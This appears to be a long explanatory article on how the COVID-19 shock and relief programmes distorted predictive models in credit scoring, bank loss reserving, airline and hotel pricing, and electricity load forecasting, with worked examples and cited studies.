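A credit bureau collects lenders' reports on who owes what and who pays on time. To build a score, analysts take borrowers' files as they stood on a past date and look up who later fell behind. Equifax's score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall 90 or more days behind within the next 24 months, according to *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Falling that far behind is the label. The inputs come from the same files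 and include past missed payments, balances, the length of the credit history, and utilization, the share of a card's limit in use. Payment history makes up about 35% of the FICO score, the best known in the United States.

Analysts commonly put the result on a scale where a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repayment)

If B is about 29, every 20-point increase in score doubles the odds of repayment. A borrower with a 3% risk of default has repayment odds of about 32 to 1, and one who scores 20 points lower has odds of about 16 to 1, or a 5.8% risk of default.

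This procedure uses past missed payments as an input and future missed payments as the label, and payment relief altered both.

### Borrowers who paid nothing and stayed "current"

Before the pandemic, lenders could report a loan in forbearance as past due, according to *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021), a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board. Section 4021 of the CARES Act required lenders to report an account as current if the borrower was up to date when the lender agreed to pause or reduce payments and then kept to the agreement. An account that was already late kept its late status, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The text of the act, as reproduced by NCLC, applied this requirement from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the national emergency ended. The emergency ended in April 2023, so the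 requirement lasted until that August.

Student loans held by the US federal government went into interest-free forbearance automatically. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a post by researchers at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reports that credit files showed the loans not already in default as current and in repayment, with no mark of forbearance. A scoring model therefore could not tell these loans from loans that people were actually repaying.

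To measure how much the rule protected mortgage borrowers, Kowalik and colleagues compared households that missed a quarter of mortgage payments in 2019 with households that did so under forbearance in 2020. The missed payments lowered credit scores by 11 to 14 points in the 2019 group and by about one point in the 2020 group.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers in a score band that normally defaults at 3%, and 100 of them are in forbearance but appear as current. When relief ends, 30 of the 100 default, along with 27 of the other 900. The band's true default rate is 5.7%, although the borrowers' scores have not changed. If q is the default rate among the 100, the band's rate is 2.7% + 0.1 × q, which equals the normal 3% only if q is 3%. The last column below uses the scale on which 20 points doubles the odds.

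| Default rate among the 100 in forbearance | Default rate of the whole band | Points by which the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 6% | 3.3% | 3 |
| 18% | 4.5% | 12 |
| 30% | 5.7% | 19 |

Refitting the model during the relief period would make matters worse, because until forbearance ends, the files include only the 27 defaults among the other 900 borrowers. A refitted model would put the band's risk at 2.7%, a little lower than before the pandemic.

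### Why scores rose in a recession

Money reported that the average FICO score reached 716 in April 2021, eight points higher than a year earlier, and that people who had scored between 550 and 599 gained 20 points. The share of people with a payment at least 30 days late in the previous year fell from 19.6% to 15%. Kowalik and colleagues also found that low scores rose most in Equifax data between March and September 2020. The 5th percentile rose 16 points and the median 5.5, while the 95th percentile barely changed. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, scores took three years to make a similar gain.

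Lenders often set terms by score tier, so these gains affected who could borrow and at what price. CFPB researchers found that 43% of people in the subprime tier, which they set at 580 to 619, moved up at least one tier within a year during the pandemic. The one-year figure for the ten years before the pandemic was 37%, so most of this movement was normal and the pandemic added about six percentage points.

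Researchers disagree about why credit scores rose faster. Goodman and colleagues attribute the change largely to forbearance. They found that among the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers, late payments declined most on mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt for which the CARES Act required forbearance. Kowalik and colleagues instead identify falling credit card utilization as the main cause. In their data, a fall of ten percentage points in utilization was associated with a gain of about nine points in the score. They estimate that falling utilization explains around 30% of the gain for the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% for the rest.

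The estimated effect of forbearance on the average credit score was small. Households that had stopped paying a mortgage under forbearance made up less than 2% of the sample. If each of these households had lost 13 points, the average score would have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020, instead of 4.4.

This calculation is convincing for mortgages. But Kowalik and colleagues left out student loans, on which the government had suspended payments for nearly everyone, and the CFPB's researchers think the new reporting probably raised the scores of people who had been behind on them. Falling utilization explains less than half of the rise. The two causes also overlap, since people in forbearance tended to pay down their other debts faster, according to *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

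Lenders had reason to care which cause was larger. A borrower who cleared a card with a stimulus payment owes less, at least for a while, but one in forbearance owes as much as before or more, and the score does not reflect it.

### The mortgage defaults that did not come

*What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?*, published by the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics in May 2021, estimated how far serious mortgage delinquency could rise when relief ended. It found that 13% of mortgage borrowers had spent at least a month in forbearance, and about a third of those were still in it. Over 70% of those still in forbearance were paying nothing. These nonpaying borrowers made up 2.9% of all mortgage borrowers, so if all of them became seriously delinquent, the serious delinquency rate would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%. The rate had been about 1.3% before the pandemic and over 6% in the Great Recession.

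The same economists warned that scores might become less reliable for telling good borrowers from bad ones. People who took forbearance had gained 14 points on average since March 2020, twice as much as people who never took it. Forbearance recipients who had started below 620 had gained 57. People with very low scores often recover, so some of that gain would have come without relief. The post gives no figure for similar borrowers who kept paying.

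There was no wave of mortgage defaults. The Philadelphia Fed's *Lessons Learned from the CARES Act Mortgage Forbearance Program and Its Aftermath* (2023) followed the estimated 8.5 million borrowers who had entered forbearance in the first year. By early 2023, 22.5% had caught up on their own and 58% had done so with help, such as a repayment plan or a change to the loan. Another 11.7% had paid off the mortgage while in forbearance or behind, and 2% were still in forbearance. The remaining 5.9%, or about 500,000 people, were behind or had defaulted.

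If 5.9% of the 100 borrowers in the example had defaulted, the band's default rate would have been 3.3% instead of 5.7%. Counting everyone who paid off early as a hidden default would raise it to 4.5%. Some of these early payers might well have defaulted in a weaker housing market, since the Philadelphia Fed says strong house prices made it easier to pay off the loan. The score was therefore too generous to the 100 borrowers, but by much less than in the example.

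Among borrowers who left forbearance between June 2020 and June 2023, 17.9% were delinquent with no plan in place, according to National Mortgage News' *The shares of 'best' and 'worst' outcomes in forbearance match, MBA finds*. Many must have found a solution later, given how few were behind by 2023. Of all the repayment plans and loan changes completed since 2020, 76.7% were current in March 2023, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) in *Share of Mortgage Loans in Forbearance Decreases to 0.55% in March* (2023). Nearly a quarter of these loans were therefore no longer current, but they were a small part of the whole market. In the New York Fed's data, the flow of mortgage debt into serious delinquency rose from 0.27% in the third quarter of 2021 to 0.50% a year later, a large relative rise from a very low level.

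Mortgage borrowers continued to get help after forbearance ended, and rising house prices gave them the option of selling. Student borrowers had no collateral to sell, and their relief lasted much longer. The New York Fed reported that less than 1% of student debt appeared as seriously delinquent at the end of 2022, partly because a government programme had just marked over $34 billion of defaulted loans as current. Three years later the share was 9.6%, according to KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*. The yearly flow of student debt into serious delinquency had jumped from 0.7% to 16.2% within twelve months, as lenders began to report missed payments again. The low delinquency rates of the relief years had therefore given very little information about which student borrowers could pay, and the missing labels took about five years to arrive.

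### Loss models that followed unemployment

Banks also predict defaults to decide how much money to set aside. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard most countries outside the United States have used since 2018, a bank reserves for the losses it expects over the next 12 months, or over the loan's whole life if the loan's risk has risen significantly. The American standard, CECL (current expected credit losses), requires banks to reserve for expected lifetime losses from the day they make the loan. It took effect for large listed banks at the start of 2020, weeks before the pandemic.

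A common calculation for either standard multiplies three estimates:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost on default × balance at default

Banks estimate the probability of default from economic forecasts, often of unemployment. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of card loans, loses half the balance on each default and expects 2% of borrowers to default when unemployment is 4%. In its past data, each extra point of unemployment raised the odds of default by 10%. At 4% unemployment, the model sets the reserve at $10 million. At 14.8%, the odds are 2.8 times as high, the probability of default is 5.4%, and the reserve is $27 million. If payment relief then keeps defaults at 1.5%, the bank loses $7.5 million.

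This concept drift made a model too pessimistic. A household that lost a job in 2009 often lost most of its income, while one that lost a job in April 2020 could receive extra benefits and pause its mortgage. According to the Philadelphia Fed (2024), earlier studies found that mortgage and car-loan delinquencies moved in opposite directions in the two recessions. The Bank of England's staff had offered a similar explanation for the problems banks reported in their survey.

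Banks adjusted the model results by hand, using what are known as overlays or post-model adjustments. Some adjustments lowered the reserve, for example by capping the unemployment rate entered into the model. In the example, a bank that entered 8% instead of 14.8% would reserve $14.5 million. Others moved expected defaults to a later date, on the view that relief had only postponed them, or added reserves for borrowers in forbearance and for hard-hit industries such as hotels. These adjustments relied on judgements about the future, and two careful banks could reach quite different ones.

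Payment pauses also caused a problem under IFRS 9, because a bank might treat one as a sign of higher risk and move the loan from a 12-month reserve to a lifetime reserve. A five-year loan with a 2% yearly risk of default has a lifetime risk of about 9.6%, so the move would multiply its reserve by nearly five. In March 2020 the board that writes the standard said a payment pause alone should not automatically trigger this move. It also told banks to consider adjusting by hand for effects their models could not capture.

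American banks added heavily to their loan-loss reserves in the first half of 2020, but their loss estimates turned out too high, and they released so much in 2021 that the industry's provisions for that year were negative. Some of those estimates may still have been reasonable, because in April 2020 nobody knew how long payment relief would last, and an expected loss is an average that includes bad outcomes that may never happen. But when a bank reports only its adjusted reserve, outsiders cannot tell how far off the model itself was.

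### Would a better model have coped?

Evidence from the previous recession suggested that more flexible models might remain reliable in a downturn. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that a deep-learning model ranked borrowers about equally well throughout 2007–2009, while the ranking by credit score got worse. However, that recession brought no general pause in payments.

*A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (Kündig and Sigrist, 2024) compares how well five models predicted mortgage defaults in each year from 2008 to 2022 when fitted to all earlier years. The data cover 538,942 mortgages that Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company, bought or guaranteed, and 35,923 of them defaulted. The models ranged in complexity from a linear model that treated loans as independent to one that combined decision trees with a hidden component that let risk vary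 by place and year.

All five models ranked borrowers well during the financial crisis. Their AUC dropped considerably in 2020 and rose again in the following years. Over the whole period, the average AUC was 0.768 for the simplest model and 0.777 for the most complex. That gain matters on billions of dollars of loans, but the added complexity did not prevent the drop in 2020. Kündig and Sigrist think that lockdowns caused defaults through a different mechanism than in earlier years.

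The definition of default probably contributed too. Kündig and Sigrist count a loan as defaulted once it is 90 days behind. By that measure defaults jumped in 2020, while credit bureau files showed late mortgage payments falling, probably because Freddie Mac's records counted payments skipped under forbearance as missed. If so, the same borrower could be in default in one data set and current in the other, and a model fitted to either would have learned something misleading about who could repay.

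After the 2020 spike, all five models predicted very high losses in a bad scenario for 2021. The two models with a component that varied over time overestimated losses the most, because they carried part of the spike forward. One of them was the tree model that had ranked borrowers best over the whole 15 years. Responding to recent events usually helped that model, but the 2020 spike lasted only one year.

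### Lenders that learned from the relief years

After relief ended, the risk was that models would predict too few defaults. Late payments on credit cards and car loans began to rise again in the third quarter of 2021 and had reached or passed their pre-pandemic levels by the first quarter of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

TransUnion, another credit bureau, compared new loans from the third quarter of 2021 with loans from the same quarter of 2017 and 2018. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports that borrowers whose scores had recently risen fell behind on new personal loans as often as pre-pandemic borrowers with scores 25 points lower. The gap was also 25 points for credit cards and 10 points for car loans. If 20 points doubles the odds, a 25-point gap means 2.4 times the odds of default and a 10-point gap means 1.4 times. TransUnion, which sells credit scores and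 so has an interest in defending them, maintained that they still ranked borrowers extremely well. Scores can rank borrowers well and still understate their risk. *The Role of Credit Scores*, an article from the St. Louis Fed, offers what it calls suggestive evidence that people whose scores improved in the pandemic differed financially from people whose scores improved earlier.

Rising scores also distorted the statistics lenders used to judge each credit tier. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board report in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (2024) that the share of borrowers with subprime scores, here below 620, fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. They also recalculated late-payment rates for the third quarter of 2023 using each borrower's score from the end of 2019.

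| Share of balances at least 30 days late | Car loans, actual | Car loans, 2019 scores | Cards, actual | Cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Prime | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| All borrowers | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The delinquency rate on subprime car loans was at its highest since 2000, but much of the rise came from safer borrowers leaving the subprime group. A lender that saw only this rate would have thought borrowers in general were in much worse trouble than they were. Driscoll and colleagues warn that the recalculated rates are not the true ones either, since some people's finances had really changed since 2019.

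Lenders also made fewer loans to risky customers early in the pandemic. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that many car loans to people with low scores were never made, and suggested that this partly explains why so few borrowers fell behind. A model fitted to loans from those months would have been based on few risky borrowers and on unusually good repayment by the rest.

The best-known lender with this problem is Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning models approve and price personal loans that banks and investors fund. Many of its loans from 2021 and 2022 defaulted more often than its models had predicted. Upstart said that government payments had kept defaults unusually low, then ended while prices were rising quickly. In 2023 it began publishing an index of how much economic conditions were raising or lowering defaults among its borrowers. Critics object that Upstart had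 sold its models as better predictors of risk than credit scores, and that anyone could have expected the payments to stop.

TransUnion's result partly supports Upstart's explanation, because across the market, personal loans to people with newly improved scores did worse than those scores predicted. But Upstart calculates its own index. If its models misjudged borrowers whose finances looked better under relief than they were, some of that error could appear in the index as a bad economy. Comparing Upstart's loans with other lenders' loans to similar borrowers in the same months would help separate model error from the effects of the economy.

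## Airline and hotel pricing after bookings collapsed

Airlines and hotels knew within days in March 2020 that bookings had collapsed, whereas lenders waited years to see how far payment relief had misled their models. Airline and hotel pricing systems ration scarce seats and rooms, but for a few months almost none were scarce. The old forecasts could do more harm later, when some kinds of customer returned and others stayed away.

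### From earlier departures to a forecast

An airline sells seats in the same cabin at many prices. United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a slide presentation on the airline's own systems, shows an invented route with nine fares from $50 to $600. The three cheapest must be booked at least 21 days ahead. Pricing staff set the fares, and a revenue management system then determines how many seats to offer at each one. Hotels do the same with rooms.

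The system starts from the booking curve, the running total of bookings for one flight from the day sales open until departure. A common way to extend the curve is the pickup method, which adds the number of bookings that earlier flights gained between the same point and departure to the bookings so far. If a flight has 60 bookings with 30 days to go, and earlier flights gained 70 in their last 30 days, the forecast is 130. A variant divides the bookings so far by the share of final bookings that earlier flights had at that point. If that share was 46%, the forecast is again about 130.

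The earlier records leave out customers whom the airline turned away, a form of censored demand. Suppose an airline closed its cheap fare five days before departure with 96 seats sold, and similar flights that kept the fare open sold three seats a day in the last week. The system adds 15 seats for the five days and records a demand of 111. Airlines call this correction unconstraining. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) points out that it requires old prices or availability, as well as old bookings, for the whole period used for the forecast.

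The store of past flights moves forward like other training windows. In the simplified system of *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022), it moves one day at a time. Amadeus, which sells revenue management software to airlines, describes a fuller version with a year of departed flights and a year of current sales for future flights. The forecaster estimates seasonal effects, weekday effects and booking curves from the departed flights, and uses current sales only to adjust individual dates.

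### How many seats to hold for the full fare

The oldest rule for setting the limits comes from Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC, who published it in 1972. Suppose a flight has a full fare of $400 and a low fare of $160, and leisure travellers book first. When one of them asks for a $160 seat, the airline can take the money or keep the seat for a business traveller who may come later. Keeping it is worth $400 times the chance that someone buys it at that price. The airline should therefore hold seats back until

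chance of selling the next held seat at full fare = low fare ÷ full fare = 160 ÷ 400 = 40%

If full-fare demand follows a bell curve, it has a 40% chance of exceeding the level 0.253 standard deviations above its mean. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, that level is 53.8, so the system holds 54 seats. If demand has fallen to a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 4, the system should hold 9.

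Real systems handle many fares and connecting journeys, often by using a bid price, the lowest fare at which the airline will sell the next seat. They still depend on a forecast of how many full-fare customers will book later.

### When a wrong limit costs money

On a 150-seat flight, a system that holds 54 seats for full-fare passengers sells at most 96 at the low fare. The table shows what happens if it still holds 54 when only eight full-fare passengers turn up. If it held nine, the correct number, it would not turn anyone away in any of these cases.

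| Leisure travellers who want a seat | Seats filled if nobody is refused | Leisure travellers refused | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 0 | $0 |
| 84 | 61% | 0 | $0 |
| 120 | 85% | 24 | $3,840 |
| 140 | 99% | 44 | $7,040 |

The second and third rows match real averages. *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), an article from INFORMS, the American operations research society, reports that US domestic flights were on average 61% full at the start of 2021, compared with 85% a year earlier. The outdated limit would have cost nothing on a flight that was 61% full. Losses would have come on the flights that holidaymakers filled first. There were many of these by July 2021, judging by a statement from Delta's chief executive that domestic leisure travel had fully recovered (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery*, 2022).

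The loss is $7,040 if there are exactly eight full-fare passengers. If their number varies as in the forecast, the ten seats left after 140 cheap tickets are sold sometimes run out, and the average loss is about $6,700.

A system that has fully adjusted to pandemic demand makes the opposite mistake when business travel recovers. Suppose it holds nine seats for business travellers, sells the other 141 cheaply and then turns away 41 of the 50 business travellers who want to book. The airline earns $26,160 instead of the $35,360 it would have earned by holding 54 seats. Replacing 2019 forecasts with 2020 ones therefore couldn't solve the problem permanently.

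### What broke in the forecasts

The pickup method assumes that a flight gains passengers as departure approaches. *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020* (Garrow, 2022), a talk by the president of the airlines' operations research group AGIFORS, reports that border closures and changing travel rules led to surges in cancellations. When cancellations outnumber new bookings, a flight's total bookings fall. Suppose flights in April lost a net 60 bookings in their last 30 days. A system that applies that loss to a June flight with 20 bookings 30 days before departure forecasts minus 40 passengers. If it uses the previous June's gain of 70 instead, it forecasts 90.

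Airlines also sell more tickets than seats, because some passengers don't turn up. An airline that expects 8% no-shows sells 163 tickets for 150 seats. If the rate rises to 30%, 36 seats fly empty, and if it falls to 2%, ten people have no seat. United's slides list "wild no-shows" among the first effects of the pandemic.

Airlines had hardly any comparable past departures to learn from. They cut capacity by 80 to 90% for months, a reduction that Garrow, in *The First 100 Days*, calls unprecedented. The software vendor Amadeus wrote that cancelled flights had left gaps in the historical database. Sander Stomph, a vice president at the Dutch airline KLM, said that the old booking curves were no longer relevant and the training data for machine-learning algorithms was no longer valid. Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group warned that travel companies would have to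 set prices from scratch. *COVID Task Force 7*, from another vendor, PROS, lists four inputs to an airline forecast: bookings so far, seats on offer, holidays and special events, and historical bookings. An analyst could enter a border closure as a special event, but, as with the supermarkets and school closures, there were no past cases to learn from.

People who still travelled booked late. Garrow gives lead times of 80 days at the beginning of the pandemic and 30 days when travel was far below normal, while INFORMS puts the booking horizon at around ten days. These figures probably measure different things, but both sources describe bookings moving closer to departure. This shift makes the share version of the pickup method forecast too few passengers. If the method assumes that 46% of passengers have booked 30 days before departure, but only 15% have, a flight that will carry 100 people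 has 15 bookings and a forecast of 33. Fare rules also made late booking expensive. On United's hypothetical route, a passenger who books ten days ahead can't pay less than $300 unless the airline changes the rules.

The largest change in the customer mix was the loss of business travellers. According to Oliver Wyman, corporate bookings fell by 85% in 2020 and were still at that level in early 2021. A fall of that size would reduce the 50 full-fare passengers in the example to seven or eight. Oliver Wyman also estimates that in a normal year such passengers make up 9% of travellers but bring in nearly a third of revenue and more than half of earnings. So late booking made forecasts of total demand too low, while old business-travel records made forecasts of full-fare demand too high.

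Alex Matson of Alaska Airlines said that many leisure travellers had travel credits and saved-up holiday, and were less sensitive to price than leisure passengers had been before.

### An airline's model for selling extras

Most airline accounts describe the failure in words, but Garg and colleagues published a deployed model's accuracy over time. An international airline used the model to price ancillaries, the optional extras sold on top of a ticket, such as a choice of seat. The model estimated each customer's chance of buying. A pricing method of this kind uses that estimate to recommend a price, so a wrong estimate leads to a poor offer.

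The airline trained the model on data from March to December 2019. Garg and colleagues write that its performance fell from 75% in training to 50% in testing. Their chart, which covers January 2020 to April 2021, shows that the measure was AUC, so by the end the model was only guessing who would buy. Its analysts had checked it thoroughly with K-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each part of the data after training it on the others, but all the parts came from the same ten months.

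AUC can fall because customers of a given kind behave differently, or because customers have become more alike, which leaves the model fewer obvious differences to rank them by. If families often buy seat choices and lone travellers seldom do, a model that can tell them apart can have a high AUC until nearly everyone travels alone. Garg and colleagues therefore looked separately for changes in the inputs and in the chance of purchase. In booking requests from March 2019 to September 2020, they found a significant shift in all five features they tested.

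| Feature | What it records | Change in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedPurchase | Days between the request and departure | Fewer days |
| LengthOfStay | Days between outward and return flights, zero for one-way tickets | Towards zero |
| GroupSize | Passengers on the booking | Towards one |
| TotalDuration | Length of the flight in minutes | Shorter |
| TripType | One-way or round trip | More one-way trips |

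These are fewer than five separate changes in behaviour. LengthOfStay and TripType partly record the same thing, because one-way tickets count as a stay of zero days. Garg and colleagues also attribute the shorter flights to the airline's decision to operate shorter routes.

Garg and colleagues used Fast Generalized Subset Scan to look for covariate shift. It learns from the old bookings how common each value is and gives every new value a p-value, roughly the share of old values at least as unusual. It then searches for the group of bookings and features with the greatest excess of small p-values. Among 1,000 values, about 50 should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The score they used to measure the excess is about 1 if 60 do and about 140 if 200 do. The method needs no pandemic data for training, so it can flag a shift as soon as a batch of new bookings arrives, but it can't show whether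 customers' chance of buying has changed.

For concept drift they used causal forests, large sets of decision trees that estimate how much an event changed an outcome for each kind of customer:

effect for customers of type x = chance of purchase in the pandemic − chance of purchase before it

This method needs purchase records from after the event. Garg and colleagues trained it on bookings up to August 2020 and tested it on September, so an airline that waited for the same amount of data would have had its first results half a year after the shock. The comparison also has no control group, so a change in season, prices or some unrecorded trait of the people who still flew would look like an effect of the pandemic.

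Garg and colleagues also tried both methods on simulated customers. Subset scanning marked 26% of the new cases as shifted, all with an advance-purchase value above 5,000, although most new cases lay around 4,000. The old data included a few cases below 4,000, and the method treated that range as normal. The causal forest, trained on 40% of the test data, marked 23% of customers as more likely to buy and under 1% as less likely. Garg and colleagues considered this the better result. But they created the shift by changing when customers arrived and describe no change in how customers chose, so it is unclear how many of the causal forest's detections were correct.

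Garg and colleagues propose running subset scanning continuously and starting a causal forest only after the share of unusual bookings stays above a limit. They suggest three possible repairs: reweighting the shifted cases, fitting a separate model for each new pattern, or setting prices by rules from experts. They did not test any of these repairs.

Deepair, an airline pricing company, funded the academic study and employed one of its co-authors, so it had an interest in showing that old pricing models needed new tools. *When Old Data Fails* (2023), a later blog post by a co-author, claims that airlines saw decades of pricing algorithms become "worthless". The study supports only the much narrower claim that one airline's model for extras stopped working. The figure is credible because the airline's own records confirm that its travellers had changed.

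### Turning the forecasts off

Airlines responded to the collapse mostly with overrides, human decisions that replace or limit a model's output. According to United's slides, the instruction was to "turn off" the forecasts in the early phases, when capacity far exceeded demand. Many airlines went back to forecasting demand by hand, according to INFORMS. Skift, a travel news site, reported in *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue* (2020) that the plunge had "stumped" the pricing software.

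Skift's *U.S. Airlines Selling Cheap Flights Far in Advance to Fill Coffers* describes how airline executives first kept summer fares steady, then overruled their systems and sold cheap tickets on many routes for dates as far ahead as their schedules ran. Whether such cuts raise revenue depends on how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose the number of buyers at price p is N × e^(−p/160), where N is the size of the market. Revenue is then highest at $160 whatever N is, so a smaller market alone is no reason to charge less on a plane with empty seats. An airline short of cash may still prefer $100 today to a higher fare later, and Skift's headline suggests that this was the aim.

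Researchers disagree about whether price sensitivity changed. Amadeus wrote that customers' willingness to pay had changed abruptly and significantly. *Modeling price-sensitive demand in turbulent times* (Meyer, Kauermann and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author from Lufthansa, found a steep drop in demand on European routes from the beginning of March 2020, but no visible trend in price sensitivity. This result is better documented than Amadeus's, although with so few bookings in those months the study could have missed a moderate change. Passenger mix may explain part of the disagreement. If price-insensitive business travellers disappeared and holidaymakers who were unusually willing to spend replaced some of them, average price sensitivity could have stayed nearly the same.

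Airlines then had to decide when to switch the forecasts back on. Air Canada began with no-shows, returning to historical data once the forecasts based on it were consistent and stable. It planned to decide market by market when to do the same for demand. Vinod (2021), in *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management*, proposed that airlines without reliable forecasts should monitor their main revenue measures and correct prices or capacity whenever results fell short of the plan. This approach detects a problem only after it has affected results, but it doesn't need a comparable past year.

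None of these accounts compares the overridden prices with what the systems would have charged, so they can't show that the overrides earned more. Air Canada had started a live trial of a new demand forecast before the pandemic. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) reports that the drop in revenue and flights made it impossible to measure the forecast's effect.

### Forecasts for the recovery

Some forecasters kept part of the old data, using Fiig and Wittman's idea of separating the patterns that survive a shock from those that don't. Suppose a route's average demand is 100 passengers, multiplied by 1.3 on Fridays and by 1.2 in August, which gives 156 for a Friday in August. If the average falls to 30 and the two multipliers hold, the new forecast is about 47. A few weeks of sales are enough to estimate the average, but estimating the August multiplier takes at least a year of data.

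Amadeus built a product called Active Forecast Adjustment, which holds seasonal and weekday patterns steady and uses errors on current sales to keep correcting the total volume, the booking curve and willingness to pay. In an October 2021 marketing case study, *Innovative airline revenue management forecasting gives SAS 30% enhanced accuracy*, Amadeus estimates that the system improved forecasts for Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) by 30% on 922 routes with 91% of the airline's demand. The case study doesn't describe the "COVID-19 baseline" used for comparison, so it may have been easy to beat. SAS expected a long-run gain of 10 to 15%.

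Amadeus also claims 1% more revenue, but this figure seems to come from a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, because the same document says that a 10% gain in accuracy can be worth 1% of revenue. The rule is plausible, since *Average booking curves draw exponential functions* cites a report that a 20% improvement in airline forecasts raises sales by 0.5 to 3%.

Other airlines added outside data. Lufthansa used case numbers and vaccination rates, and Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security. Alaska Airlines found that searches for "vaccine appointment" led bookings by about a week. Sabre, another vendor, reported that adding records of online flight searches cut its average error in predicting the size of the 250 largest North American markets from 17.7% (17.2% in Garrow's slides) to 6.3%. The size of a whole market is easier to predict than full-fare demand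 on one flight, and Garrow and colleagues don't say in which months Sabre ran the test.

The sources could also contradict each other, and a Lufthansa manager said that someone then had to decide. Air Canada designed its machine-learning program with such conflicts in mind. The program compares its own forecast with the traditional one, finds where they differ most and suggests a correction, which an analyst can accept, change or ignore. Before the pandemic, the program had improved accuracy by an average of more than 25% across 60 routes. During the pandemic, the airline added artificial data for different recovery scenarios, but Garrow and colleagues report no accuracy figure for that version.

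Meyer and colleagues explain that refitting their model more often would have been too slow. They updated it regularly on the past two years of departures, but its inputs described only the flight and the time left before departure, so it treated a sale made in June 2020 like one made in June 2019 if the flights left at the same hour and in the same season. They added the date of sale, the day of the year of the sale, and daily case numbers at both ends of the route. They also began to include flights that had not yet departed, which gave them newer data but a less reliable estimate of the seasons. The 6% revenue gain they report comes from a 2016 field trial of the original model, so it does not measure how the extended one performed.

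The most detailed hotel result comes from a 32-room property on the Italian island of Elba, where Heo, Viverit and Pereira (2023), in *Does historical data still matter for demand forecasting*, tested two pickup methods from July to mid-September 2020. The classic method averaged recent pickup from the current season. The new one also used the same weeks of earlier years and weighted each year equally, so 2020 had a weight of only one-sixth if all five earlier years were included.

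| Average error (MAPE), 28 days ahead | Current season only | With earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| July | 37.2% | 4.5% |
| August | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| September | 28.7% | 3.3% |
| Whole period | 23.9% | 4.6% |

The earlier years helped most at the beginning and end of the season, when last week's bookings are a poor guide to next month's. For forecasts one day ahead, the two methods were about equally accurate, with errors of 2.3% and 2.1%. Records from before the pandemic could therefore still be valuable, but this hotel was an easy case because it was busy that summer, and a nearly full hotel is easier to forecast. Heo and colleagues note that many city hotels that relied on business guests were struggling at the time. They also give no error for an ordinary year, so we can't tell how much of the 23.9% error was due to COVID. *A Novel Deep Learning Model for Hotel Demand and Revenue Prediction*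 (Farhangi, Huang and Guo, 2022) reports that a new model beat existing ones on data from eight American cities, but it compares research models, so it doesn't show how well the systems hotels were using performed.

Airlines changed their plans less than early talk of worthless data suggested. United wrote in 2022 that the lessons of the pandemic would refine its earlier plans but not revolutionize them. One of those plans was continuous pricing, which can set any fare instead of choosing from a fixed list. Air Canada and Qatar Airways also gave it more emphasis. JetBlue moved to a newer Sabre system, which the vendor advertised as better at responding to current market activity, according to Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up*. At the 2021 AGIFORS conferences, several airlines said they didn't want their systems optimized for extremely rare events.

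Researchers were still working on the underlying problem years later. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* skips the forecast but still relies on the past, because it calculates bid prices directly from historical bookings. *Dual-Temporal LSTM with Hybrid Attention for Airline Passenger Load Factor Forecasting* (2026) criticizes existing methods for assuming that demand is stable or linear, and for forecasting by the month or quarter when airlines need daily figures for each flight.

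## Re-running models on 2020 data: electricity demand and bank trading risk

The airlines' accounts do not show what their pricing systems would have earned without staff intervention. Researchers can answer that kind of question for electricity demand and bank trading by rerunning a model on the days of March 2020, using only the data that existed beforehand, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

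Electricity forecasting and bank trading risk both have the records needed to re-run models on 2020 data. Meters record all the electricity customers use, so demand is fully observed except during blackouts, and markets record the price changes that determine a bank's trading losses. These outcomes are available within about a day. Grid operators and banks also score their forecasts routinely, so their usual error is known. By contrast, Refinitiv's survey of investment models counted the firms that reported harm but didn't measure how large the harm was. Economists can also re-run their forecasting models, but they have only a few monthly or quarterly outcomes from 2020 to score them against.

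### Forecasting tomorrow's electricity

Grids can store little electricity, so power stations have to produce about as much as customers use at every moment. Operators plan from a forecast of the next day's load, the total consumption in each hour or quarter-hour. Most forecasting models use the weather, the calendar and recent load. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) gives a usual error of around 1% for the main type of model used at the researchers' employer, the French electricity company EDF.

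Lockdown changed the amount and timing of electricity consumption. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that demand fell by up to 21% in New York City and by 25% in Italy. In France and Italy, the weekday demand pattern came to resemble a Saturday's.

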